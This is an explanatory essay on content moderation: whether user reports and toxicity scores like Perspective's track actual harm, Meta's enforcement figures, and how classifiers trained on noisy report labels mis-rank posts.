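A hundred reports are strong evidence if a hundred strangers each decided to send one, but much weaker evidence if one person asked a group chat to report the post, because those reports reflect little more than that person's opinion.

Groups sometimes coordinate their reports. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study with 25 people who had flagged posts, cites a case in which fans on the Chinese platform Weibo organized mass reporting. During the German survey, after public announcements about trusted flaggers, people attacked the REspect! reporting portal and the survey link, and Quint and colleagues removed 156 inauthentic responses.

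Nobody outside the platforms knows what share of reports comes from campaigns like these. The researchers in Germany couldn't rule out that some of their genuine reporters were acting strategically, and 19% of those reporters said they reported to advance a cause. But coordinated reports can be accurate. Friends of a woman who is receiving death threats may well organize to report every threat, and all of their reports would be right. A platform has to read the posts and compare them with a written rule to distinguish these friends from a fan club trying to silence a critic.

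Dropping reports altogether would be unpopular. The people interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets*, most of them from marginalized groups, often didn't understand what happened after they flagged something, but they strongly believed that platforms must offer flagging.

### How much one report changes

People who report harmful posts usually want the platform to act, and a randomized experiment on Twitter measured how often it did. For *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) collected 6,000 tweets over two months. Nearly all contained slurs about disability, and the rest denied the Holocaust. The day after each tweet appeared, he randomly chose whether to report it. The two groups were otherwise alike, so any difference in removals came from the reports.

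Twitter was 66% more likely to remove a tweet within three weeks if it had been reported. The increase was 1.4 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 2.1% to 3.5%. About one report in 70 led to a removal that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Reports had no significant effect on account suspensions. For 6.6% of the reported accounts, Twitter announced that it had found a violation but imposed no visible penalty, so it may have acted in ways that couldn't be observed.

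The experiment also measured effects on the people targeted, which is closer to measuring harm. Most of the tweets were replies, and when Jiménez-Durán reported one, the person it replied to spent about 10 minutes more per week on Twitter. The effect was stronger when the tweet was an attack than when friends were talking. He found no sign that people posted less hate after he reported their tweets. More time on a site is an ambiguous outcome, but it suggests that reports can help targets even when the people reported don't change their behavior.

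Twitter's low removal rate limited what any report could achieve. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and violent ones were no more likely to disappear than the rest. Both studies' data predate the current X, and Jiménez-Durán sent only one report per tweet, so neither shows what fifty reports of the same tweet would do there now.

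### Meta waits for a report

Meta's automated filters scanned for any violation of its rules until the company began waiting for reports. Zuckerberg said the filters made too many mistakes and would now focus on illegal and high-severity violations. Fortune (2025) lists terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams as examples.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was more worried about the company's weaker enforcement than about the end of fact-checking, which got most of the attention. According to Fortune, he was concerned that Meta would now rely on users to report bullying, harassment and content about self-harm. User reports are likely to work worst where the audience approves of the post. If members of a private group encourage one another to starve themselves, perhaps none of them will want to report it. Meta kept some automatic protection for teenagers,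 including hiding bullying from them.

Meta's figures since then cover both kinds of error, though not on one consistent basis.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1 or 2 in every 10 removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | higher, for which Meta gave no figure |
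| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook, above 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Precision around 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Most other categories of violating content remained about as common. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the rise to a spike in sharing in March. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta used large language models to close gaps in enforcement.

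Violent and graphic content is the main exception. Its reported prevalence roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, but the causes changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes. This is the clearest admission that the new approach let more violating content through. Meta says the third-quarter rise came largely from changes to how reviewers label the samples, and it attributes the 2026 rise to real-world events. In March 2026, it said its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so even the last two rows may not be fully comparable.

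### Why the mistakes fell

The fall in mistakes may not be due to relying on user reports, because Meta changed several things at once. It switched off automated systems that made too many errors, gave others additional signals, raised the confidence required for a removal, and in some cases required several layers of review. Any of these changes could reduce mistakes even if users never reported anything.

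A platform can also reduce its mistakes by removing fewer posts. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company estimates the number of wrongful removals from the number of removals and their precision. A platform that removes a million posts with 85% precision makes 150,000 mistakes. If it removes half a million the next quarter with the same precision, it makes 75,000. The company could then announce that it had halved its mistakes, although each removal was as likely to be wrong as before.

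Something like this probably happened at Meta. It took action on less content in a range of policy areas in early 2025, and it attributes part of that decrease to the changes meant to prevent mistakes. The published error rates also support this. In December 2024, Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals were wrong, not counting its work against large spam attacks. By mid-2026, the worldwide figure was 8% to 9%. The error rate therefore fell by at most about 60%, while the number of mistakes in the United States fell by 75%. Fewer removals would explain the difference, though the comparison is rough because the figures cover different places and periods.

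Meta also relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, including those on hate speech. The digital rights group SMEX argues that these changes affect how Meta assesses and reports violations, so its stable prevalence figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms. If a company stops prohibiting an insult, it no longer counts toward the prevalence estimate, even if people post it as often as before.

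Wider reliance on reports may still have helped. A post that someone has objected to is probably more likely to break a rule than one picked out by a weak filter, and the experiments on abuse offer some evidence for this. Meta's overall precision figures for Facebook and Instagram combine removals that began with a user's report and removals that began with its own software. Meta could publish separate figures so that the two can be compared.

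## Does hostile speech coincide with harmful speech?

Perspective, a free toxicity scorer run by Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on the judgments of paid readers instead of user reports. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it launched in 2017 and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times was among the publishers that used it. Perspective measures something close to hostility, so it is a good guide to harm only if hostile comments are usually the harmful ones.

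### A definition based on leaving

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign that grew out of video game culture. Jigsaw concluded that abuse stops people from expressing themselves and makes some give up on conversations altogether. It cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed.

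On this view, driving someone out of a discussion is itself a harm, even if the comment contains no threat and breaks no law. That person loses the chance to speak, and everyone else loses what they would have said. "Toxicity" suits this argument better than "hate speech", which usually means an attack on a group, because people can hound someone off a forum without mentioning any group. "Toxicity" is also broader than "abuse", which implies a victim, since a comment can make a discussion unpleasant without being aimed at anyone. Jigsaw also wanted its scores not to depend on the topic, reasoning that people can discuss controversial subjects in good faith.

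Some of the training data came from Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) used crowd workers to label more than 100,000 comments for personal attacks, then trained a classifier on the labels and used it to score 63 million more. The classifier performed about as well as the combined judgement of three workers. Most of the attacks it found did not come from a few malicious users, so banning the worst offenders would not have stopped most of them.

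For Perspective, Jigsaw asked the broader question of how toxic a comment was. At least ten workers rated each comment from "very toxic" to "not toxic" on a four-point scale, without seeing the conversation around it. According to Rieder and Skop, the instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". If three in ten workers called a comment toxic, the model learned to give it a score of 0.3. A score of 0.9 therefore means that nearly all readers would probably call the comment toxic, not that it would do a lot of damage.

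Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave, so a comment has to meet both conditions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labeling instructions joined the conditions with "or" and so required only one. A worker who found a comment rude but doubted that anyone would leave over it could still mark it toxic. The labels could therefore omit the part of the definition that connects rudeness to a harm.

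Conversation AI warned early on that the models made too many errors for automated moderation. It suggested using the scores to help human moderators choose what to review.

### Tone and substance

Researchers who study political talk distinguish incivility from intolerance, which a toxicity label mixes together. Incivility is a rude or hostile manner of speaking, whatever the content, while intolerance is content that denies people rights, dignity or equal standing, however politely it is expressed.

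*Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) draws on two earlier accounts of this distinction. Papacharissi argued in 2004 that bad manners do little harm to democracy compared with attacks on social groups. In 2022 Rossini treated incivility as a matter of tone and intolerance as a matter of substance, and noted that intolerant speech doesn't have to be rude. She also found that the two occurred in different settings. Intolerance appeared, for example, in discussions about minorities among like-minded people, who presumably have little reason to quarrel with or report one another.

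The two distinctions give four combinations. These invented comments could all appear under a news story about a planned prayer room:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | "Muslims are vermin. Run them out of town." | "Whoever drew up this parking plan is a bloody idiot." |
| Polite | "I wish them well, but Muslims shouldn't be allowed to buy homes here." | "I'd prefer the site across the road, which has more parking." |

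A perfect rudeness detector would remove both comments in the top row, including the harmless insult to the planner, and keep both in the bottom row, including the harmful proposal to stop Muslims from buying homes. The label "harmless" is approximate, because four hundred such insults in one evening could harm the planner. A model that scores each comment separately can't detect that kind of pile-on.

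Some philosophers go further and defend incivility. Pradel and colleagues report their arguments that marginalized groups have often needed to be rude to win equality, and that rules of good manners tend to favour people who already have power.

### Perspective and the evening news

Perspective can also be inaccurate about rudeness itself. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with human ratings of 219 excerpts, each about 200 words long, from three American television programmes from February 2019. Two students rated every excerpt on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude and calm to agitated, and the researchers averaged the results.

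| Programme | Human rating (10 = least civil) | Perspective score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* (Fox News) | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* (MSNBC) | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| *NewsHour* (PBS) | 3.87 | 0.17 |

Both methods ranked *Hannity* as the least civil. The students found *NewsHour* clearly more civil than Maddow's programme, while Perspective rated Maddow's programme as more civil than *NewsHour*. Across all the excerpts, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

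One reason was sarcasm. An MSNBC excerpt that mocked the president as "his majesty" and suggested that somebody read the Constitution to him got 7.75 from the students and 0.15 from Perspective. The insults on Fox were more direct, with phrases like "you psychos", and closer to the online comments Perspective was trained on.

Perspective also reacted to ordinary news vocabulary. The researchers put 2,671 words from the programmes into five neutral sentences, such as "They whispered WORD to themselves". The words "killed", "raped" and "shooting" each raised the score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or higher, as did several names for identity groups and "Dick", which the broadcasts used only as a person's name. News about violence can hardly avoid words like "killed", and people describing what happened to them often use harsh language. On *NewsHour*, a woman who said powerful men had sexually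 abused her called such men disgusting and evil.

This was a hard test for Perspective, which was built for online comments, and the researchers had chosen many of the excerpts because they seemed especially rude or polite. Perspective did reasonably well at giving civil speech low scores. Only one excerpt that the students considered civil or borderline scored above 0.5.

Perspective did poorly on political posts, however. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Gervais and colleagues on tweets from members of Congress. At the best possible threshold, Perspective's F1 score for political incivility was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

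### Hate without rude words

Suppose someone writes, "Funny how it's always the same families who own the banks." This is an example of what researchers call implicit hate. The sentence contains no insult and names no group, but readers who know the old myth about Jewish bankers may recognize it as antisemitic. Others may take it as a complaint about inequality.

Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which Perspective systematically missed implicit hate, and another study in which it detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. Perspective also misclassifies counterspeech as hate when people argue against hate and may repeat some of its words. It scores one short text at a time, without information about who is speaking, whom they are addressing or what came before. The banking comment would get the same score in a neo-Nazi forum as in a seminar on antisemitism.

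These classifiers can catch some polite prejudice. Detoxify, an open-source model trained on comments that Jigsaw released, gives "Women are not as smart as men" a toxicity score of 0.63. A rater would have little trouble judging that sentence on its own, because its meaning is explicit. Harder cases depend on knowledge from outside the text, which a rater may also lack. In real-world tests, Perspective performed very poorly at detecting hate speech but still beat the models that academic researchers had built.

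### What the public wants removed

If people generally wanted platforms to act on intolerance and ignore rudeness, their judgements could supply better labels. To test whether they do, Pradel and colleagues showed each of 5,130 American adults one post and asked what a platform should do: leave it alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account.

The posts were about gay people, billionaires or a truck driver with Christian bumper stickers. For each target, one version expressed opposition without being toxic, such as a wish that Hollywood would stop promoting stories about gay couples. Other versions were rude, intolerant ("your kind is not welcome here") or threatening ("I will punch them in the face").

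Compared with the non-toxic opposition, rudeness raised support for some kind of action by 19.3 percentage points, intolerance by 19.2, and threats by 41.9. A second experiment, with 3,734 people, used attacks on Democrats and Republicans and had similar results. Rudeness and intolerance each added 21 or 22 points, and threats added 52.

On average, people drew a line at threats but treated rudeness and intolerance alike, though responses varied by target. Participants wanted action against intolerance more often than against rudeness when the target was gay people, but less often when it was billionaires, and there was no difference for the Christian driver. Overall, 58% of participants wanted some action on posts about gay people, compared with 36% for the Christian driver and 21% for billionaires. This partly fits the scholars' theory, which treats attacks on protected groups as worse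 than other attacks. But it also means the same kind of language would get different labels depending on how raters feel about its target.

Few people wanted strong measures. About 11% favoured removing rude posts about gay people, and about the same share favoured removing intolerant ones. About half wanted platforms to do nothing about the intolerant posts. The sample was younger, better educated and more Democratic than the country as a whole, so a more representative one would probably have wanted even less moderation.

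The participants also had trouble separating tone from substance. Of those who saw a rude post about one of the three targets, 45% said "uncivil" described it best and 42% chose "intolerant". Of those who saw non-toxic opposition, 45% called it intolerant and 39% called it civil. Paid raters who only have to decide whether a comment is "toxic" would probably confuse tone and substance at least as much.

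### What happens when someone hides the hostility

Hiding rude comments could still prevent harm if rudeness spreads. An insult that hurts nobody may provoke a worse one, and as the exchange continues, people with something useful to say may leave.

The best evidence for this comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). In 2022 the researchers recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. After recording what every participant saw for two weeks, the extension spent six weeks hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them, chosen at random. It mostly used Detoxify to score the text and hid anything above 0.3, which was 6.6% of what the platforms would otherwise have shown this group, without leaving an obvious gap in the feed.

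People who saw less toxicity wrote less of it. The average toxicity of their posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no significant change on YouTube. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that seeing hostility leads people to write more of it. But the outcome is a toxicity score, so we can tell that people became less rude, not whether they did less harm.

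Other results from the experiment cast doubt on Perspective's definition. If toxic comments make people leave, hiding them should keep people on the platform, but the treated users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%, and the platform offered them 27% fewer ads. Their time on YouTube also fell, while their time on Twitter didn't change significantly. They spent about two more minutes a day on other social media, where the extension hid nothing.

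People may keep reading things they would rather not have seen. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, the same researchers found that toxic posts made participants 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that participants wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Profanity had no such effect, and participants found the profane post more entertaining than its milder version. Hate and profanity both attracted attention, but only hate seemed to make readers worse off, which roughly fits the distinction between intolerance and incivility.

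Two larger trials found no contagion from offensive comments. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) studied 200,000 members of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names, in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*. In the first trial, the site hid a comment only after someone had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would remove it. This cut views of offensive comments by just 12%, probably because most people had read them before the site hid them.

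In the second trial, Nextdoor scored new posts with Perspective almost immediately and hid those that scored 0.70 or above. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but members visited and posted as often as before and wrote as many offensive posts and comments.

The trials don't necessarily contradict the browser experiment, because hiding hostility may change behaviour only where there is plenty of it. Nextdoor members without the filter saw roughly one offensive post in every 1,700 post views. The browser extension used a much lower threshold on more hostile sites and removed about one item in fifteen.

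*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), which Jigsaw partly funded, reports a newer experiment that measured readers' mental health directly. The 664 participants installed an extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. For some of them, it hid posts that scored above 0.33 on Perspective. After six weeks, this group's symptoms of anxiety and depression had worsened by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the control group. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of non-toxic content at random had no such effect.

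The treated users also became lonelier, especially those whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers suggest that the filter removed part of people's social lives along with the hostility. Hiding your cousin's furious post about the school board spares you the swearing but also keeps you from knowing what is on her mind. This is a single study of desktop users, and its result is surprising enough to need replication, but it is a rare test of whether a toxicity score predicts harm.

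These experiments mainly measured effects on ordinary readers, who may react differently from the people under attack. In Jiménez-Durán's Twitter experiment, the targets of hateful replies spent more time on the site after he reported those replies. Jigsaw's original worry could therefore be right about targets even if conflict keeps bystanders reading. Hartmann and colleagues make the similar point that the same comment can repel some readers and engage others, so its effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

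The evidence that removing content prevents physical harm also covers a narrower category than rude speech. Grüning and Katsaros cite research linking Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, to fewer hateful posts and fewer hate crimes. Calling a planner an idiot would rarely count as clearly illegal.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and Jigsaw's move to new challenges. Jigsaw is not offering direct help to customers switching to another tool.

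Researchers will lose Perspective as a measuring instrument as well as a moderation tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 50 of them, social scientists used it to measure online discussion. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter their training text. A model trained on filtered text could get a good safety score from the same classifier, and the classifier's mistakes would go unnoticed at both stages.

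Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without letting users keep an older version. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat such a check on the live service. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, and they want Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave annotators.

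They argue that researchers should own the replacement and keep it independent of the systems it evaluates. It should have numbered versions, a stated definition of what it measures, and information about who is speaking to whom. Its scores should also show how much people disagree about a comment.

Detoxify, an existing alternative to Jigsaw's model, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits its idea of toxicity. Newer models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma apply a policy that the user writes, so a platform could have them flag intolerance but not rudeness. But their results then depend on how the policy is worded, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that changes to these prompts are tracked no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model.

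## What does a model learn when its labels record objections?

People report some harmless posts and don't report many harmful ones. A model trained on reports learns the combined effect of both. Simple algebra is enough to determine when its scores still rank posts by harm.

Call a post's features x. They might include its words, its topic and its author. Three quantities determine how often people report posts with those features:

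- h(x) is the chance that such a post is harmful.
- a is the chance that someone reports a post if it is harmful.
- b(x) is the chance that someone reports such a post if it is harmless.

A report can come about in two ways. Either the post is harmful and someone reports it, or it is harmless and someone reports it anyway. Adding the two gives the overall chance of a report:

r(x) = a·h(x) + b(x)·(1 − h(x))

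With enough examples, a good classifier trained on reports produces scores close to r(x), while the platform wants h(x). If b is the same for every post, the formula becomes

r(x) = b + (a − b)·h(x)

The scores are wrong as estimates of harm, but as long as b is below a, a post with a higher chance of harm always gets a higher score. A platform that sent its 1,000 highest-scoring posts to reviewers would therefore pick the same posts as if it had known h.

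If b varies with the topic, that guarantee no longer holds. Posts on a topic that annoys people start from a higher score even when they are harmless, so they can outrank posts that are more likely to be harmful but are on a topic that annoys fewer people.

### Politics and cooking

This illustrative example applies two rates from the first flagging experiment by Enock and colleagues to harmful and harmless posts about politics. Participants in that experiment flagged 47.1% of abusive comments and 1.3% of mildly critical ones. The rates for cooking posts are assumptions, set at 47.1% for harmful posts and 0.1% for harmless ones. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 posts in each group.

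| | Politics | Cooking | Cooking, with twice the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) | 200 (2%) |
| Harmful posts that users report | 47 | 47 | 94 |
| Harmless posts that users report | 129 | 10 | 10 |
| Average score, r | 1.76% | 0.57% | 1.04% |

Politics and cooking are equally harmful in the first two columns, but politics scores three times as high. About 73% of the reported political posts are harmless, compared with 17% of the reported cooking posts. Doubling the harm in cooking would still leave its score well below that of politics. The scores would match only if harm in cooking reached about 3.5%.

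The distortion matters much less when a post's features make the harm obvious. A cooking post with a 90% chance of being harmful would score about 42%, far above any harmless political post. At these rates, a political topic raises a harmless post's score by as much as a 2.6% chance of harm raises a cooking post's. The distortion would hardly affect a platform that deletes only posts with very high scores. It would have more effect on a feed-ranking formula that subtracts points for every predicted report, because most posts are harmless and small differences between low scores can change their order.

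The gap could be larger than in this example. In the climate experiment, participants flagged 4.6% of criticism of their own side. If people reported harmless political posts that often, a cooking post would need nearly a 10% chance of being harmful to score as high as a political post that was certainly harmless.

In practice, a varies too. In a private group where everyone approves of the harmful posts, a is close to zero, so those posts could score below an ordinary argument about taxes, however harmful they are.

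### Learning from noisy labels

Computer scientists call labels "noisy" when they sometimes differ from the truth. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive the same formula in a more general form, in which a and b can both vary from one example to the next. They require a to be greater than b for every example. If the two were equal for some kind of post, reports would give no information about whether those posts were harmful.

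Much of the earlier research assumed that both rates were constant. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) explains, for an application in astrophysics, that the only difficulty in that case is finding the right threshold. But if people report 47.1% of harmful posts, a post that is certain to be harmful scores only 0.471, so a system that acted only on scores above 0.5 would never act.

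In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues proposed a way to correct for constant error rates. Training normally penalizes a model according to how far its prediction is from the label. Their method instead uses a weighted sum of the penalties for both possible labels, with weights chosen so that the labelling errors cancel out on average. With the political rates above, a reported post would count as about 2.2 harmful examples minus 1.2 harmless ones, and an unreported post would count as 1.03 harmless examples minus 0.03 harmful ones. The method works only if the engineers know a and b.

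Menon and colleagues also prove two encouraging results for error rates that vary, but reports don't meet the conditions for either. One applies when a given post would be equally likely to be mislabeled whether it was harmful or harmless, and that chance is always below one half. In the flagging experiment, participants missed more than half of the abuse but rarely flagged criticism.

The other result covers labels that are most often wrong for borderline cases and become more reliable as cases get clearer. Under some further conditions, a model trained on such labels still ranks examples correctly. This pattern of errors plausibly describes an annotator struggling with ambiguous comments, but not a reader who reports a plainly harmless opinion because he can't stand it. Without some such link between the errors and the true probability, Menon and colleagues find no general guarantee that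 the ranking stays correct.

Collecting more reports doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of r(x). *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this using simulated data with known true labels. Models trained on uncorrected labels stopped improving by about 50,000 examples. In one version, the labels missed 40% of the true cases and contained no false alarms. With 60,000 examples, a model trained on those labels was right 51% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true labels. A model that used the known error rates and adjusted for how past decisions had shaped the data reached 74%. Accuracy fell to 69% when the error rates and the adjustment were estimated from the data.

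The Oracle Test, a thought experiment described in *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the same point without data. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still be wrong. The politics and cooking example already assumes perfect estimates of the report rates, so better prediction wouldn't change the ranking.

### Views, demotion and adaptation

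A model trained on whether anyone ever reported a post would partly learn which posts become popular, because people can only report posts they have seen. Suppose one viewer in 10,000 would report a harmful post and one in 100,000 would report a harmless one. If 50 people see the harmful post and 50,000 see the harmless one, the chance of at least one report is 0.5% for the harmful post and 39% for the harmless one.

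X avoids this problem by predicting each viewer's reaction separately, but a platform can still learn only from the people it showed the post to. *Ground(less) Truth* calls this kind of gap "selective labels". In the standard example, courts can observe whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail.

Demotion also changes who sees a post. A demoted post may mostly reach the author's followers, who are more likely to agree with it and less likely to report it. A model retrained on the new data could then learn to rate such posts as acceptable, even if strangers would have found them threatening. Promotion can have the opposite effect by showing an argument to the people most likely to object. Report rates therefore depend partly on the platform's earlier rankings.

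A similar effect appears in the hospital program that used cost as a stand-in for illness. Guerdan and colleagues re-examined that program, treating high cost as a label for medical need. Across the whole population, the label was wrong for 37% of patients without the need and 38% of patients with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. This is consistent with closer supervision raising enrolled patients' costs, whether or not they were very ill. Acting on the predictions appears to have changed what the label measured. Demoting a post would probably lower the number of reports rather than raise it, because fewer people would see the post.

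This problem affects labels from paid raters less. A rater who sees a comment in isolation gives the same answer whether the platform promoted it or buried it, although the platform's past decisions can still influence which comments it sends to raters.

Authors also adapt. A campaigner who notices that posts about one subject reach fewer people may drop the subject or switch to code words. Someone who wants to drive a family out of town may learn to say so politely. In both cases, the features the model learned become a worse guide to harm. X's new label for posts written to attract replies suggests that authors had already adapted to its reward for replies. Measuring how much this matters would require a platform's own records of who saw which posts and when.

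### Topics as shortcuts

A model can also learn to treat a topic as a sign of abuse even when every label is correct, because of how researchers chose the examples. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that abusive posts make up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, so a random sample mostly contains harmless ones. To save money, researchers often search for words or subjects that tend to attract abuse. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls this topic-biased sampling.

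Wiegand and colleagues examined a popular collection of about 16,000 tweets built in this way, 35% of them abusive. It contained many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and a large share of those were sexist. The words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In a collection closer to a random sample of Twitter, the top words were insults and swear words.

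The researchers trained a classifier on the football-heavy collection and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were. When the researchers removed 25 topic words from the collection, the classifier's F1 score on that collection fell from 80.5 to 74.7 out of 100. A classifier trained on this collection scored between 53 and 62 on five other datasets.

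Besides topic, a classifier could use authorship as a shortcut. One account had written 99% of the tweets labelled racist, so the classifier could score well by recognizing that person's style and favourite subjects.

The effect of sampling may be smaller than these comparisons suggest, because the collections also came from different websites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied both kinds of sampling to the same source. The F1 score for abusive posts was 65.6 with near-random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling on Wikipedia comments, and 33.7 and 28.9 on comments from news sites. The website therefore affected the score more than the sampling method did. But they didn't repeat the football test, so their results don't rule out that topic sampling leads models to mislabel harmless posts about the chosen topics.

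Razo and Kübler also describe a proposal to find abuse on Reddit by collecting posts with similar numbers of upvotes and downvotes, on the grounds that these are controversial. A measure of conflict can shape a model by determining which posts enter the training data, even if raters then label every post by a different standard.

Harmless examples can create shortcuts too. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) studied 160,000 Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled for toxicity. They used software to sort the comments into 20 topics and found that 11, such as page edits, sources and image copyright, were largely specific to Wikipedia. These 11 topics made up 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

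When the researchers trained a classifier on those 11 topics alone and tested it on tweets, it caught more of the abusive tweets but also labeled many more normal ones toxic. It had apparently learned to associate normal comments with editing Wikipedia, so it tended to label almost anything else toxic.

More data of the same kind again made no difference. Tripling the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with the same balance of toxic and normal ones, left average accuracy on the tweets unchanged. Removing the normal comments about Wikipedia-specific topics from the full dataset raised the share of hateful tweets that the classifier caught from 62% to 67%, and the share of normal tweets it correctly left alone from 96% to 97%. These gains are modest, but it is unusual for both kinds of error to fall at once.

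### Newer models

Large language models learn from far broader text than these collections, and a platform can give them written instructions instead of training them on thousands of labelled posts. They can still associate certain topics with toxicity. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on comments that human annotators had judged harmless. Roughly half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly classified as toxic contained no offensive terms. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are." without context.

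When asked to explain these mistakes, the models gave vague, formulaic answers. The researchers instead asked each model to imagine who would write a given comment and in what situation. They then measured whether the imagined scene was closer in meaning to a topic, such as politics, than the comment was, and compared the results for harmless comments the model had flagged with those for harmless comments it had passed.

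In all three models that Wang and colleagues tested this way (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B), debate, conspiracy and politics were much more prominent in the scenes for wrongly flagged comments. GPT-4 Turbo made the fewest mistakes, but its mistakes were the most strongly associated with particular topics. An imagined scene isn't a record of how the model reached its decision, so this comparison alone can't show that the topic caused the error. In a separate test, though, putting topic cues in front of comments changed how often the models wrongly flagged them.

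These models are much less capable than current ones, which may make fewer such mistakes. But better models don't remove every source of bias. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) points out that bias can come from the underlying model, the platform's policy or the past moderation decisions the platform supplies as examples. If those decisions mostly concern posts that users reported, the examples could reintroduce the reporters' preferences.

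Direct tests on real platforms are rare because platforms keep most of their training data private. Enock and colleagues note that platforms don't usually publish even how much content users flag. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, is a partial exception. *VLM as Policy* (2025) describes how the platform took 50,000 videos from four queues over six months and had experienced moderators judge them against its policies. But those labels record policy violations, so they can't show what a model trained on user reports would learn. The case that such a model confuses controversial topics with harmful ones therefore rests on the algebra, the flagging experiments and similar failures in public datasets. Outsiders don't know how large the effect is on any particular platform.

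### Correcting the score

A platform could measure the error rates itself. It would draw a random sample of posts within each topic, including posts that nobody reported, and have trained reviewers apply a written harm definition to all of them. It would then look up which ones users had reported. The reported share of the harmless posts is an estimate of b for that topic, and the reported share of the harmful posts is an estimate of a. Solving the earlier formula for h gives

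h(x) = (r(x) − b) ÷ (a − b)

For politics, this is (1.76 − 1.3) ÷ (47.1 − 1.3), or a 1% chance of harm. For the more harmful version of cooking, it is (1.04 − 0.1) ÷ (47.1 − 0.1), or 2%. Cooking now correctly ranks above politics.

The sample has to be large because harm is rare. Among 10,000 political posts, about 9,900 would be harmless, and users would have reported about 129 of those. Chance alone could shift the estimate of b by about 0.2 percentage points in either direction, so a true harm rate of 1% could be estimated at anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.5%. Only about 100 posts would be harmful, so the estimate of a could easily be off by 10 points.

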